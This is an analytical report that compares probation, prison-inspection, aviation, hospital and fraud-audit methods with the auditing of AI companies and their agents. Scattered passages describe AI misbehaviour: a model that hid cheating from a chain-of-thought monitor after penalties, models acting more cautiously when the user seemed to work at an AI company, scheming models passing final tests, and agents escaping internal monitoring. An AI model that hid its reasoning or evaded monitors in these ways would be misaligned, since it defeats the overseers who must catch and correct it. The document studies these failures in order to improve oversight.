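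A few studies suggest that supervision works better when it comes with help. At Petersilia and Turner's California and Texas sites, people who took part in more treatment, work or similar programmes reoffended 10% to 20% less. They were not assigned to these activities at random, so they may have been more motivated to begin with. *An Intensive Supervision Program That Worked* (Paparozzi and Gendreau, 2005) compared 240 high-risk parolees under intensive supervision with 240 under traditional parole, and linked success to treatment services and to the attitudes of officers and their organisation.

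### Hawaii's HOPE programme and its replication

Hawken and Kleiman report that before Hawaii's HOPE programme began, more than half of the high-risk probationers with scheduled monthly drug tests failed them, and another 14% didn't turn up. In theory, anyone could have passed by stopping a few days before the test. Some were probably too dependent on the drug to stop. Probationers also had little reason to try, because officers usually responded with a warning.

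Asking a court to revoke someone's probation took the officers about four hours of paperwork, so they waited until a person had a long record of violations. When a request cited a tenth violation, Judge Steven Alm wanted to know what had happened after the first nine. In 2004 he started HOPE (Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement) with about 35 people. They took random tests, six a month at first, and each violation brought a guaranteed penalty, usually a few days in jail. A two-page form replaced the long report, and most hearings took place within 72 hours.

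In the original HOPE pilot, the share of participants' drug tests that were positive fell from 53% to 4% within six months. In a comparison group, it fell from 22% to 19%. The groups differed at the start, but the way they were tested probably understates HOPE's effect, because its participants took random tests while the comparison group took only scheduled ones, which are easier to pass. Probation officers thought that some of the comparison group had also improved after seeing HOPE participants arrested in the shared waiting room.

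A randomised trial in Hawaii gave similar results. Bulman reports that over a year, 13% of HOPE participants' drug tests were positive, compared with 46% for people on ordinary probation. Police rearrested 21% of HOPE participants and 47% of the ordinary probation group, and courts revoked probation for 7% and 15% respectively.

These were remarkable results, and dozens of other places copied the programme. The federal government then paid for a larger trial in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas, in which researchers randomly assigned 1,504 people to HOPE or ordinary probation. The results appear in the National Institute of Justice's *Rigorous Multi-Site Evaluation Finds HOPE Probation Model Offers No Advantage Over Conventional Probation* (2018):

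| Outcome | HOPE | Ordinary probation |
|---|---|---|
| People who missed a visit to their officer | 30% | 44% |
| People with any violation | 89% | 82% |
| Total violations | 3,770 | 3,134 |
| People arrested again | 40% | 44% |
| People whose probation a court revoked | 25% | 22% |
| People convicted again | 28% | 26% |

HOPE participants had about 5.1 recorded violations each, compared with 4.1 for the comparison group, but they also took many more tests. The groups did not differ significantly overall in arrests, revocations or convictions. *Outcome Findings From the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment* (Lattimore, MacKenzie and colleagues, 2016) concludes that HOPE seems unlikely to produce better outcomes at lower cost for broad groups of moderate- and high-risk probationers. The project's final report, *Evaluation of the Honest Opportunity Probation With Enforcement Demonstration Field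 Experiment* (2018), found that HOPE cost significantly more over the first six months.

Poor implementation doesn't explain the difference very well. According to CrimeSolutions, the researchers scored each site on 11 essential parts of the programme, and every site reached a 60% standard on at least nine. Some sites were slow to hold hearings, though, and 22% of the participants were low-risk, whereas Hawaii's pilot had started with the people most likely to fail. The researchers emphasise what ordinary probation was like in each place. Random tests and guaranteed penalties may help a lot where officers have been ignoring most violations, and much less where they already respond.

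Before recommending more frequent checks, an AI auditor should find out what the company did about the problems it already found. If reviewers never opened 150 of last month's 200 alerts, doubling the number of alerts won't help. HOPE's founders cut the time needed for each report before they added people, and they expanded the programme over several years so that the courts could keep up. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for pausing an activity also depends on having enough people to investigate alerts.

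The four-site trial also included a measurement that AI auditors could copy to distinguish better behaviour from the effects of closer monitoring. Officers tested HOPE participants far more often, so the official drug tests were not a fair way to compare the groups' drug use. The researchers therefore gave both groups the same saliva test a year after enrolment, and HOPE participants were significantly less likely to fail it. Only 149 people took this test, all of whom had agreed to an interview and a swab, so the result is weaker than the others.

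### How Dublin's prison passed its audits

Prison inspectors have to find harm that staff may be committing and victims may be afraid to report. Under standards based on the Prison Rape Elimination Act (PREA) of 2003, an outside auditor must examine each US federal prison every three years. The women's prison at Dublin, California, had a PREA audit in May 2017. The pandemic delayed the next one until September 2021.

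In *Prison Rape Elimination Act (PREA) Audit Report*, Winges-Yanez (2022) describes how she carried out the 2021 audit, and much of her method was sound. She toured every housing unit except a Covid isolation unit, which she viewed through the door and on camera. She used a site plan to make sure she saw every bathroom, utility room and office. She interviewed 39 staff members and other officials, and she interviewed prisoners too, most of them in private in a closed room. She had also read press reports from July 2021 about sexual misconduct at the prison.

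Staff had been abusing women at Dublin for years by then. Six days after the auditor left, the FBI arrested Ray Garcia, who had been warden until that summer. A jury convicted him in December 2022 of sexually abusing three prisoners, and courts have convicted at least six other former employees, including the chaplain.

The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported on the wider problem the same month. It found that employees had sexually abused women in at least 19 of the 29 federal prisons that had held women during the previous decade. Dublin and another prison, at Coleman in Florida, had passed PREA audits while several employees were abusing women there. The authorities had moved all the women out of Coleman two days before the auditor arrived, so the auditor couldn't interview any of them. The subcommittee also found a backlog of about 8,000 internal affairs cases.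 Its investigation started from known abuse and worked back through the agency's records, whereas a PREA auditor starts from a list of standards.

Dublin's audit was predictable. Staff first put up notices about it on 12 March, more than six months before the visit, although the auditor mentions a minimum of only six weeks. The prison's compliance manager completed a questionnaire in April. By the time of the visit, one person was compliance manager, associate warden and acting warden, and so was responsible both for preventing abuse and for running the prison under inspection. This may have been a temporary result of the warden's departure, but it is unlikely to have encouraged prisoners to complain.

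The notices had a good purpose, which was to tell prisoners how to write to the auditor in confidence. Three prisoners wrote, two before the visit and one after. But a prison could display a permanent address for complaints without announcing the date of an inspection.

Winges-Yanez's method of choosing prisoners was also partly predictable. She took the first name on the first page of a list, the second name on the second page and so on, then added people she met at work and people from groups that the rules require auditors to include. Anyone who knew the pattern and had the lists could have worked out some of the names. There is no sign that anybody at Dublin did so, but a random number generator would have easily prevented it.

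Fear was probably a bigger obstacle than selection. Suppose that 20 of the 752 prisoners had suffered abuse, the auditor interviewed 30 prisoners at random, and each victim had a 25% chance of telling her about it. She would have about an 18% chance of hearing from at least one victim. If every victim felt safe enough to talk, the chance would be about 55%. Only the 752 is a real figure, but the example shows how much depends on trust. A closed door keeps staff from overhearing, but they may still know who was interviewed, and prisoners have to live with them after the auditor leaves.

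For the same reason, a lack of complaints was weak evidence. Before the visit, the auditor contacted Just Detention International, which works to end sexual abuse in detention, and learned that it had received no reports from Dublin in the previous 12 months.

It is also unclear how much control the Federal Bureau of Prisons (BOP) had over the final text. A letter about PREA oversight from the Office of Senator Schatz cites the final report under a title ending "with BOP edits". The edits may have been harmless corrections or redactions, but an auditor who lets the inspected organisation edit a report should publish a list of the changes.

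Better-designed inspections do seem to reduce abuse. In *Does Torture Prevention Work?* (2016), Richard Carver and Lisa Handley studied 16 countries over about 30 years and found that visits by independent monitors were associated with less torture, particularly when monitors could come unannounced and interview detainees in private. Other safeguards had a stronger association, above all what police did in the first hours of detention, such as letting detainees see a lawyer. The study compared countries and did not randomly assign inspections, and it concerned torture rather than sexual abuse by prison staff. Still, the finding is consistent with Dublin, where the auditor held private interviews but did not arrive unannounced.

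An AI auditor who talks to a company's engineers faces a milder form of the same problem. If the auditor interviews one engineer and then asks about a specific incident, the manager can guess who mentioned it. Interviewing everyone on a small team protects whoever spoke up. The auditor should also choose the team from a complete staff list and ask about people who have recently left or moved, since the Coleman audit shows that the most useful witnesses may no longer be there.

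### Where AI systems differ from people under supervision

An AI auditor can often review what an agent did and rerun the situation, but a probation or parole officer can do neither with a person. If the company recorded the agent's whole run, the auditor can read it months later, as Anthropic did with its January incident. The auditor can also restart the model from the same point and see what it does. Replays aren't exact, because a model's answers vary, outside websites change, and the model may recognise the repeat as a test. But 200 replays can show whether a harmful action was a rare accident or something the model does one time in ten.

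This advantage disappears if the log is missing. A drug test can reveal something that nobody wrote down, but a replay needs the original instructions and the state of the tools. Lessons from supervision are therefore most useful in settings without stored text, such as deployments for customers whose data the company doesn't retain.

A person on parole is in only one place at a time, but a company can run thousands of copies of a model at once. If the copies complete a million tasks a day, a fault that affects one task in 10,000 causes 100 failures a day, which may all happen before anyone reviews the first. But a fault found in one copy is probably present in all of them, so the auditor can learn about the rest from it, whereas one parolee's failed test is little evidence about other parolees. Copies can also communicate and work together, as the agents in OpenAI's evaluation did, and an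 auditor who reads each run separately may miss a plan they share.

The biggest difference is what follows a violation. HOPE tries to change behaviour by making people expect a penalty. There is no good reason to assume that a few days without work would have such an effect on a model. Companies instead correct a model by retraining it, changing its instructions or taking away a tool. A correction can reach every copy within hours, which is much faster than persuading 1,000 people one by one.

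But retraining can teach a model to evade detection, much as a person under supervision can learn to avoid a test date. Researchers at OpenAI reported in 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing about cheating in its chain of thought, it often kept cheating but stopped writing about it, so the monitor recorded fewer violations. An auditor should therefore test a corrected model with a check the company did not use in training.

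Deterrence still matters for the people who run the system. Engineers decide whether to leave a test running after an alert, and managers decide how many reviewers to hire. They know when an audit is due and may care about the consequences, so evidence about inspections and penalties applies to them much more directly than to the model.

### The methods side by side

| Method | Settings reached | Notice | Typical blind spot | Evidence of reliability | Nearest counterpart in AI auditing |
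|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office visit | The officer's own office | Usually weeks | Everything between visits | Halving visits for low-risk people made no significant difference in Philadelphia | Interviews with company staff |
| Home visit | The rooms the officer enters | None or some | Hidden areas; life outside the home | Trials tested it only as part of a package; the Garrido case shows a serious failure | Inspecting a test environment in person |
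| Contacts with family or employers | Home or work, through other people | None needed | What those people don't see or won't tell | Little separate evidence | Reports from customers and other outside firms |
| Scheduled drug test | The few days before the date | Often a month | Use that the person times to avoid the test | Many in Hawaii failed anyway, but a pass proves little | A known test before a model's release |
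| Random drug test | The few days before each test | Hours | Isolated use between tests | 10% for a single three-day trace with one test a month; 50% with six | A random sample of recent logs |
| Location tracking | Everywhere with a signal | None needed | What the person does there; ignored alerts | Lower failure rates in Florida, in a study that wasn't randomised | Network and tool-use logs |
| Prison inspection | Rooms, documents and interviews inside the prison | From none to six months | Abuse that victims are afraid to report | Audits passed Dublin and Coleman; results across countries favour surprise and private interviews | An on-site audit of an AI company |
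| Review of body-camera footage | Encounters that an officer records | None once the footage exists | Encounters before or without recording; footage nobody watches | No detectable effect of wearing cameras in Washington, DC; little evidence on reviewers | Review of stored agent runs |

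## Observing ordinary use: methods from aviation, medicine and fraud detection

Scheduled checks and official records leave most of a working day unobserved. Airlines, hospitals, fraud examiners and housing researchers have found ways to observe more of it, and AI auditors could copy most of these methods.

### Watching normal flights

Airlines regularly test their pilots in simulators and on check flights. A bad result can cost a pilot their job, so pilots have every reason to follow the rules closely while an examiner is watching. In the 1990s, Robert Helmreich's research group at the University of Texas worked with airlines on a different method, the Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA), which observes normal flights. The UN's aviation agency published a manual for it in 2002. The audit works as follows:

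1. Managers and pilots' representatives agree that nobody will use the observations to punish a pilot.
2. A trained observer asks a crew for permission to sit in the cockpit, and the crew may refuse.
3. The observer notes difficulties such as bad weather, the crew's errors, and how the crew dealt with both, but leaves out names, dates and flight numbers.
4. The observer's notes go to a trusted third party. Airline and pilot representatives then check them for mistakes.
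5. The airline chooses a few problems to fix, tells its pilots the results, and repeats the audit some years later.

Helmreich reported in 2000 that 54% of the errors observers recorded were deliberate departures from procedure, although only 2% of these had consequences for the flight. Pilots who expected punishment would probably not have broken rules in front of an observer, so the promise not to punish them seems to have worked. At Continental Airlines, observers saw 70% fewer unstable approaches to the runway in 2000 than in 1996. The airline had no comparison group and changed its training between those years, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement came from the audit.

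The main costs are training the observers and paying for their time, since each observation takes a whole flight. Observers see only the crews who agree to be observed, so the manual treats frequent refusals as a sign that pilots don't trust the audit.

At an AI company, an observer could sit with the staff who handle alerts during an ordinary shift. The observer might find that staff open the log for only 70% of the alerts they close, and report that figure without naming anyone. This confidentiality would need limits, because an observer who sees an agent attacking another company must report it. Staff should know beforehand what the observer will have to report.

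### Reading hospital charts for warning signs

Many hospitals use the Global Trigger Tool to look for harm to patients. Each month, a hospital draws about 20 completed patient records at random. Two reviewers, usually nurses, separately spend up to 20 minutes on each record looking for triggers, which are signs that something may have gone wrong, such as an unplanned return to surgery or a dose of the drug that reverses an opioid overdose. If reviewers find a trigger, they read the surrounding notes to decide whether the patient's care caused harm, and a doctor confirms the result.

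David Classen and colleagues compared this method with two others in 2011, using the records of 795 patients at three US hospitals. The trigger reviews found 354 harmful events, automatic indicators based on hospital data found 35, and voluntary staff reports contained four. The reviewers also counted temporary and unavoidable harm, so the 354 events weren't all mistakes. Even so, a manager relying on voluntary reports would have had almost no idea how often patients were harmed.

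The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services reached a similar conclusion in 2012. Doctors identified harm in the records of a national sample of Medicare patients, and investigators then asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting systems had captured it. The systems had captured only about 14% of the events. In most of the other cases, staff had not thought they needed to report the event, so clearer definitions might help more than warnings about concealment.

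For AI, triggers could include a user writing "that's wrong", an engineer undoing an agent's changes, or someone stopping a run halfway. If the auditor links conversations by account, they could also include a user returning two days later and mentioning being in hospital. Reviewers use these triggers only to find the important part of a randomly drawn record, not to choose which records to read, as with the screens described earlier. The auditor can therefore still project the results to the whole frame.

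The two nurses together spend about 13 hours a month reading 20 records. Such a small sample is useful only because harm is common in hospitals, where Classen and colleagues found it in about a third of admissions. For AI systems, the method suits frequent problems, such as agents' work that somebody had to redo. Auditors would still need 30,000 records for a harm that affects one conversation in 10,000.

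### Tips and complaints

Every two years, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners publishes a study of workplace frauds that its members have investigated. Its 2024 report covered 1,921 cases, of which 43% were detected through a tip. Internal audits uncovered 14%, management reviews 13% and external audits 3%. Just over half of the tips came from employees and almost a third from customers or suppliers.

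Like Facebook's 97% figure for hate speech, these percentages leave out undetected cases. Suppose a company has 200 frauds, half visible to colleagues and half carried out by managers working alone. Tips expose 40 of the visible frauds and none of the others, while audits expose another 10 of each kind. Tips then produced two-thirds of the 60 detections but exposed only 20% of all the frauds. If the company cut its audits because tips "find most fraud", it would lose its only way of catching the managers working alone.

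Tips are too useful for an AI auditor to ignore. A channel for tips from users, employees and outside firms costs little to set up, and most of the expense is in investigating them. The auditor should receive copies of tips directly, because a company that filters them first may remove complaints about the people doing the filtering. Publishing how many tips arrived and how long the company took to answer would also help people see whether reporting a problem achieves anything.

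### Covert testers and donated conversations

A person looking for a flat seldom knows what the agent offered other people. Researchers therefore use paired tests, in which two people of different races but with similar incomes and needs ask about the same advertised home. Each tester separately records what the agent said and offered. In 2012, the Urban Institute ran more than 8,000 such tests in 28 US metropolitan areas for the federal housing department. Agents told Black renters about 11% fewer available homes than equally qualified white renters, and Black buyers about 17% fewer. Agents seldom refused to meet anyone, so many of the Black testers would have seen no reason to complain.

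The study needed more than 16,000 contacts with agents and covered only advertised homes and the early stages of a search. An AI auditor can run paired tests far more cheaply. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes a paired test by Transluce, which gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The differences were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to people who seemed to work at AI companies. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones did not.

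An evaluator who works from a company account may therefore see a slightly better-behaved model than the public does. To avoid this, testers can set up accounts for simulated users, each with an ordinary name, history and way of writing. In 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, opened ChatGPT accounts as 13-year-olds. It also sent 60 risky prompts repeatedly through developer access and judged 53% of the 1,200 replies harmful. This result shows that the model could give such replies, but not how often real teenagers get them, because the group chose the prompts to provoke bad answers and developer access may lack some of the app's protections.

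Many companies' terms of use forbid fake accounts, so an auditor may need a senior manager's permission to use them, as with a test alert. Simulated users also ask only the questions their creators thought of.

Donated conversations avoid that problem because real people wrote them. Wenting Zhao and colleagues collected a million conversations for the WildChat dataset by offering free ChatGPT access to people who agreed to share what they wrote. But people who know that researchers will read their conversations probably leave out the most private subjects. An auditor could instead invite a random sample of existing users to donate last month's history, which they wrote before they knew about the study. If only 500 of 5,000 users agreed, the auditor would still learn little about the other 4,500, but might find problems that nobody had looked for.

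Experts disagree about how much ordinary use can teach an auditor. Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, as arguing that auditors must sample a model when it doesn't detect that it is being audited. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of interactions don't help people anticipate new problems. Both seem right, because random samples measure how common a harm is today but can't show what problems a new tool will cause.

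### Inspectors who stay at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began stationing inspectors at power plants in the late 1970s, and extended the programme to every site after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Most plants have two or more resident inspectors, who have offices on site, attend meetings, and watch tests and repairs. Federal rules give them the same immediate access as regular employees. Staff may not warn one another that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks them to. The commission normally moves inspectors to another plant within seven years, so that they don't become too close to the people they inspect.

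Inspectors stationed at a plant can see a hurried repair at night as well as a rehearsed demonstration. It is hard to measure how much safety this adds, because every operating plant has inspectors and there are none without them for comparison. Inspectors on site can also miss serious damage. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin lining. The damage had developed over years while inspectors were stationed there, and later reviews found that the commission had not properly followed up signs of the leak.

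Resident inspectors are expensive, and the plants cover most of the cost through fees. But the plants can't choose their inspectors or refuse them entry, so the inspectors are much more independent than an AI evaluator working under contract.

### The case for inspecting training

Before AI companies promised continuing access, Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argued that testing only the finished model comes too late. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, is mainly worried about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer doesn't want. A scheming model could pass its final tests if it chose carefully when to misbehave and outsiders couldn't understand its reasoning. A checkpoint, a version saved earlier in training, might be less careful or easier to understand, and so reveal a goal that is later hidden.

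Apollo proposes three kinds of inspection:

- **Checkpoint tests.** The developer runs an evaluator's tests on saved versions of the model, or lets the evaluator question those versions directly.
- **Data inspections.** The evaluator examines the training examples, the practice tasks, the model's attempts at them and how they were scored.
- **Process reviews.** The developer keeps a record of each problem it noticed during training and what it did in response.

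Process reviews are the least obvious of these but may be the most useful. A developer that notices alarming reasoning may train the model on examples of nicer-looking reasoning, perhaps ten times in one run. Together these corrections may only hide the problem, as happened when OpenAI penalised a model for writing about cheating. Someone who tests only the finished model can't tell how many corrections the developer made.

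Companies worry that such inspections would expose trade secrets. Apollo replies that training data is valuable mainly in bulk, so evaluators can work on the company's computers while the company limits how much data leaves those computers. Ideas that fit in one sentence, such as a new model design, are harder to protect, and Apollo relies mainly on confidentiality agreements to keep them secret. Evaluators could start with an old training run, or with the data used between two checkpoints that behave very differently. They could work while training continues, so Apollo expects no delay to releases.

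Apollo admits that it is very uncertain whether scheming would be much easier to detect during training, and that nobody has yet seen a model of this kind emerge. It also planned to run these assessments itself, so it isn't a neutral judge of whether companies need them. But the argument for recording corrections holds even if models don't scheme, because an auditor would want the same record to check whether a company had fixed a model's habit of giving bad medical advice or only trained it to pass the test.

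### The promises of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies embed outside evaluators. He wrote that evaluators at Anthropic would get access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories set five conditions:

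1. Evaluators control their own reports. No AI company owns them, does other significant business with them or makes payment depend on their findings.
2. Companies embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them publish their disagreements.
3. Evaluators can explain their methods and access, speak directly to the board, and publish their findings after a time-limited redaction process.
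4. Companies don't retaliate over unwelcome findings, and evaluators' funding is secure enough to survive them.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the company's highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff. Companies may make exceptions for the sensitive data of customers and other third parties.

Accenture, Anthropic's first choice, doesn't appear to meet the first condition because it has business ties with Anthropic. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic also pays Accenture directly for its work, but was discussing trials with nonprofits that would use their own funding.

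### The disputed dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator inside a company depends on staff being willing to talk. In early October, three OpenAI safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, announced the company had fired them. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Korbak, who had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion. He wrote that the only reason the company gave him was the way he had communicated with METR, and that it gave no details. Balesni said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied leaking its intellectual property.

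OpenAI denies that it fired three safety researchers for raising concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said they had violated its policies on sensitive information and that the breach went beyond what they had described. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that the company suspected them of leaking information about its model designs to an outside safety researcher. Security officers found some of them had used disappearing messages with that person. The three say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

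OpenAI has not made its evidence public, so outsiders can't judge which account is right. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the fired researchers feared their firings had already made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because staff who don't know which conversations are allowed may avoid all of them.

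A written rule would help, such as Anthropic's, which tells employees to share information with METR except in listed categories like model architecture. The law offers less help. California's SB 53 protects some safety staff who report serious dangers, but the recipients it lists are government authorities and certain people inside the company, not private evaluators such as METR.

### What embedded evaluators can see

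OpenAI tried embedded evaluation in the summer. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic's agreement with METR followed in October. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models.

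| Arrangement | People and time | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, from 21 July | Two people for three weeks | Internal code, documents and some technical staff; escorted on site | A broad summary; OpenAI could redact it, and the evaluators could not disclose the redactions |
| METR at Anthropic, announced 15 October | Six people | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No veto over findings; narrow redactions that METR can dispute in public |
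| SecureBio at Anthropic, announced 15 October | Not stated | Material for reviewing one chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo at OpenAI, announced 16 November | Six people for four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and records of corrections; OpenAI chooses which staff they interview | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

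Even with limited access, the summer trial revealed gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports that the researchers estimated only about 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring. OpenAI's 99.9% figure from March covered only internal coding, so the two figures don't contradict each other. The researchers also found several ways for agents to escape monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers have not verified the fixes.

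Apollo's work at OpenAI is close to the training assessment it proposed in July. Apollo will examine, among other things, whether training rewarded models for covertly working against their developers. But it can't publish what an employee tells it, even if it is true, unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

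ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and that Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers. That makes Goodfire's work closer to consulting than to an audit, though it may well make the models safer.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. That seems correct, since OpenAI says assessors get access to only "some of the same internal resources our researchers used". METR can set its own priorities, but only within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls these agreements a first phase, so the terms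 may improve.

### Objections to embedding, and the replies

Critics worry that evaluators who share an office with a company's staff will become reluctant to criticise them. In Krywko's article, the legal scholar Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Some evaluators have ties to company staff even without this arrangement. NPR reports that METR works from a research centre it shares with staff from AI companies, and that some people at METR have close friends or partners who work for the companies.

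Anthropic has compared METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators station inside large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison gives some reason for concern, because after the financial crisis, a 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors had often been too deferential to the banks.

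Supporters can answer that an outsider who never enters the company avoids friendships with its staff but learns much less. Moving evaluators every year or two would limit the problem, though each newcomer would need time to learn the company's systems. A second organisation could also review a sample of the same evidence without working in the office.

A more practical objection is that auditors lack capacity. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell argues that six people can't audit a frontier AI company because they will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. The summer investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion supports his argument. The outside researchers had only six days on site and had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, whose results were often wrong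 or overconfident.

But evaluators don't have to read everything. Six people who each read records for six hours a day, at five minutes per record, could read about 95,000 in a working year of 220 days. That is enough for three random samples of 30,000, but it would leave no time for interviews or experiments. In practice, evaluators will have to choose a few questions, and they should list the ones they left out. METR has begun to produce results this way, publishing reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November.

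Secrecy is harder to resolve. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish, because leaked findings might help competitors. Companies have a legitimate interest in protecting their designs, and evaluators can still test a model without seeing its architecture. But the researchers OpenAI dismissed had warned that new architectures could make models harder to understand or control. Evaluators can't check that concern directly if a company won't show them the design, and they may not find the problem until the model is finished.

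Even evaluators that refuse payment from AI companies need the companies' goodwill, as METR has disclosed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only legal requirements would change this. A law could guarantee evaluators access, as it does for nuclear inspectors, and fund them through a fee on every large developer.

However, better terms would not let METR's team at Anthropic read customers' conversations, and the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions also allow companies to withhold sensitive customer data. An evaluator working inside an AI company may be able to watch its engineers' agents without seeing a patient ask the chatbot about a dose. To find out how often the chatbot answers such questions dangerously, an auditor would still need simulated accounts, donated conversations or customers willing to search their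 own logs.

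## Estimating what the audit missed and stating the result

Even an auditor with every kind of access described so far would miss some harm, because reviewers leave most records unsampled and misjudge some of those they read. Four checks help the auditor estimate how much: planting known cases, having a second team repeat part of the work, reading records that an automatic screen cleared, and comparing independent detection channels.

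### Planting known cases

The most direct way to measure a detection rate is to add harmful records to the reviewers' queue without telling them. If an auditor plants 50 and reviewers flag 40, the detection rate is about 80%, with a 95% range of roughly 67% to 89%. In the first section's example, reviewers found 24 harmful conversations in a 5% sample of a consumer app's conversations, which gave an estimate of 600 in total. Uncertainty about the detection rate alone would give that estimate a range of about 540 to 720.

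Airport security depends on this method because real attackers are so rare that there is hardly any other way to measure how often screeners miss one. In 2015, undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security tried to carry hidden weapons and explosives through checkpoints. Fortune (2015) reported that screeners missed them in 67 of 70 tests. Officials confirmed the figure to CNN, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *TSA screeners failed to detect banned explosives, weapons at multiple airports*. Allowing for chance, screeners were missing at least 88% of such items.

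In one test, an agent set off a metal detector, but officers still failed to find the fake explosive taped to his back. The follow-up failed after the machine had worked, much as in OpenAI's June alert. An auditor who plants a test case should record how far it got through the checks, as well as whether someone caught it.

The official results remain secret. In his Senate testimony, *Frustrated Travelers* (Roth, 2016), the department's inspector general said his office had run eight covert testing audits since 2004 and called the latest results "troubling and disappointing". The press figure may come from a different round, since it concerned dozens of airports and the inspector general's September results covered eight airports, according to The Washington Times (2015). Roth blamed technology, human error and procedures. By June 2016 the screening agency had listed 22 major corrective actions,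 of which 21 were still open.

Planted cases can be harder or easier than real ones. John Pistole, a former head of the screening agency, objected that testers know its procedures and can hide things better than any terrorist, ABC News reports. He was apparently talking about earlier tests. Roth said that the testers in the September round had no special knowledge or training, according to Techdirt's *TSA*.

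In AI audits, planted cases are more likely to be too easy, because the obvious source is harm that the company has already caught. An auditor could also use cases that came to light only through victims' complaints, and report the detection rate for subtle cases separately. Planted cases should be a small share of the queue, since reviewers who see harm often will probably pay more attention than usual.

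### Repeating part of the work

A second team can re-inspect some of what the first team inspected, as in the Gujarat experiment. Federal teams check at least 5% of state inspections of US nursing homes each year, mostly by watching the state inspectors at work but sometimes by inspecting the home again. *Nursing Homes* (2010), by the US Government Accountability Office, examined 1,139 of these repeat inspections from 2002 to 2008. In 161 of them, or about 14%, the federal team found at least one serious problem that the state team had missed, meaning that a resident had suffered harm or was in immediate danger. In about 70%, the federal team found a less serious problem that the state team had missed.

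The 14% is a share of inspections, so it doesn't mean that state inspectors found 86% of the serious problems. It probably also understates their mistakes, because the federal team misses things too. GAO warns against projecting the results to all inspections, because the federal agency did not choose the homes at random.

A repeat inspection is useful only if both teams see roughly the same thing. The federal team comes 10 to 30 working days after the state team, brings a similar number of staff and includes at least half of the residents that the state team sampled. For each new problem, it also has to decide whether the state team could have found it at the time. An auditor who repeats an AI company's review should make the same judgment, because the second team may have logs that the first team never received.

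Miss rates varied widely between states. Federal teams found missed serious problems in 5 of 14 repeat inspections in South Dakota, whereas GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2008) reports seven states with none up to 2007. Small samples explain some of this variation, since a state with the average miss rate would have about a 12% chance of a clean record over 14 inspections. The 2008 report also says that federal staff who watched state inspectors at work saw poor investigative skills and difficulty putting evidence together to decide whether it showed a violation, a difficulty that more reading time would not fix.

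The second team also needs to be independent of the first. *CMS Could Improve Oversight of States' Use of Contract Surveyors* (HHS OIG, 2026) found that the federal agency CMS hires some of the same contractors for repeat inspections that states use for the original ones, and that it could not readily tell which inspections contractors had carried out. AI auditing has few qualified firms, so the same conflict could easily arise.

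Repeating the review works poorly when harm is rare. In the consumer app example, reviewers read 30,000 conversations and missed about six harmful ones. If a second team re-read 1,000 of the conversations the first team had passed, it would have only about an 18% chance of encountering any of the six. Planted cases are more practical there because the auditor controls their number.

### When reviewers agree

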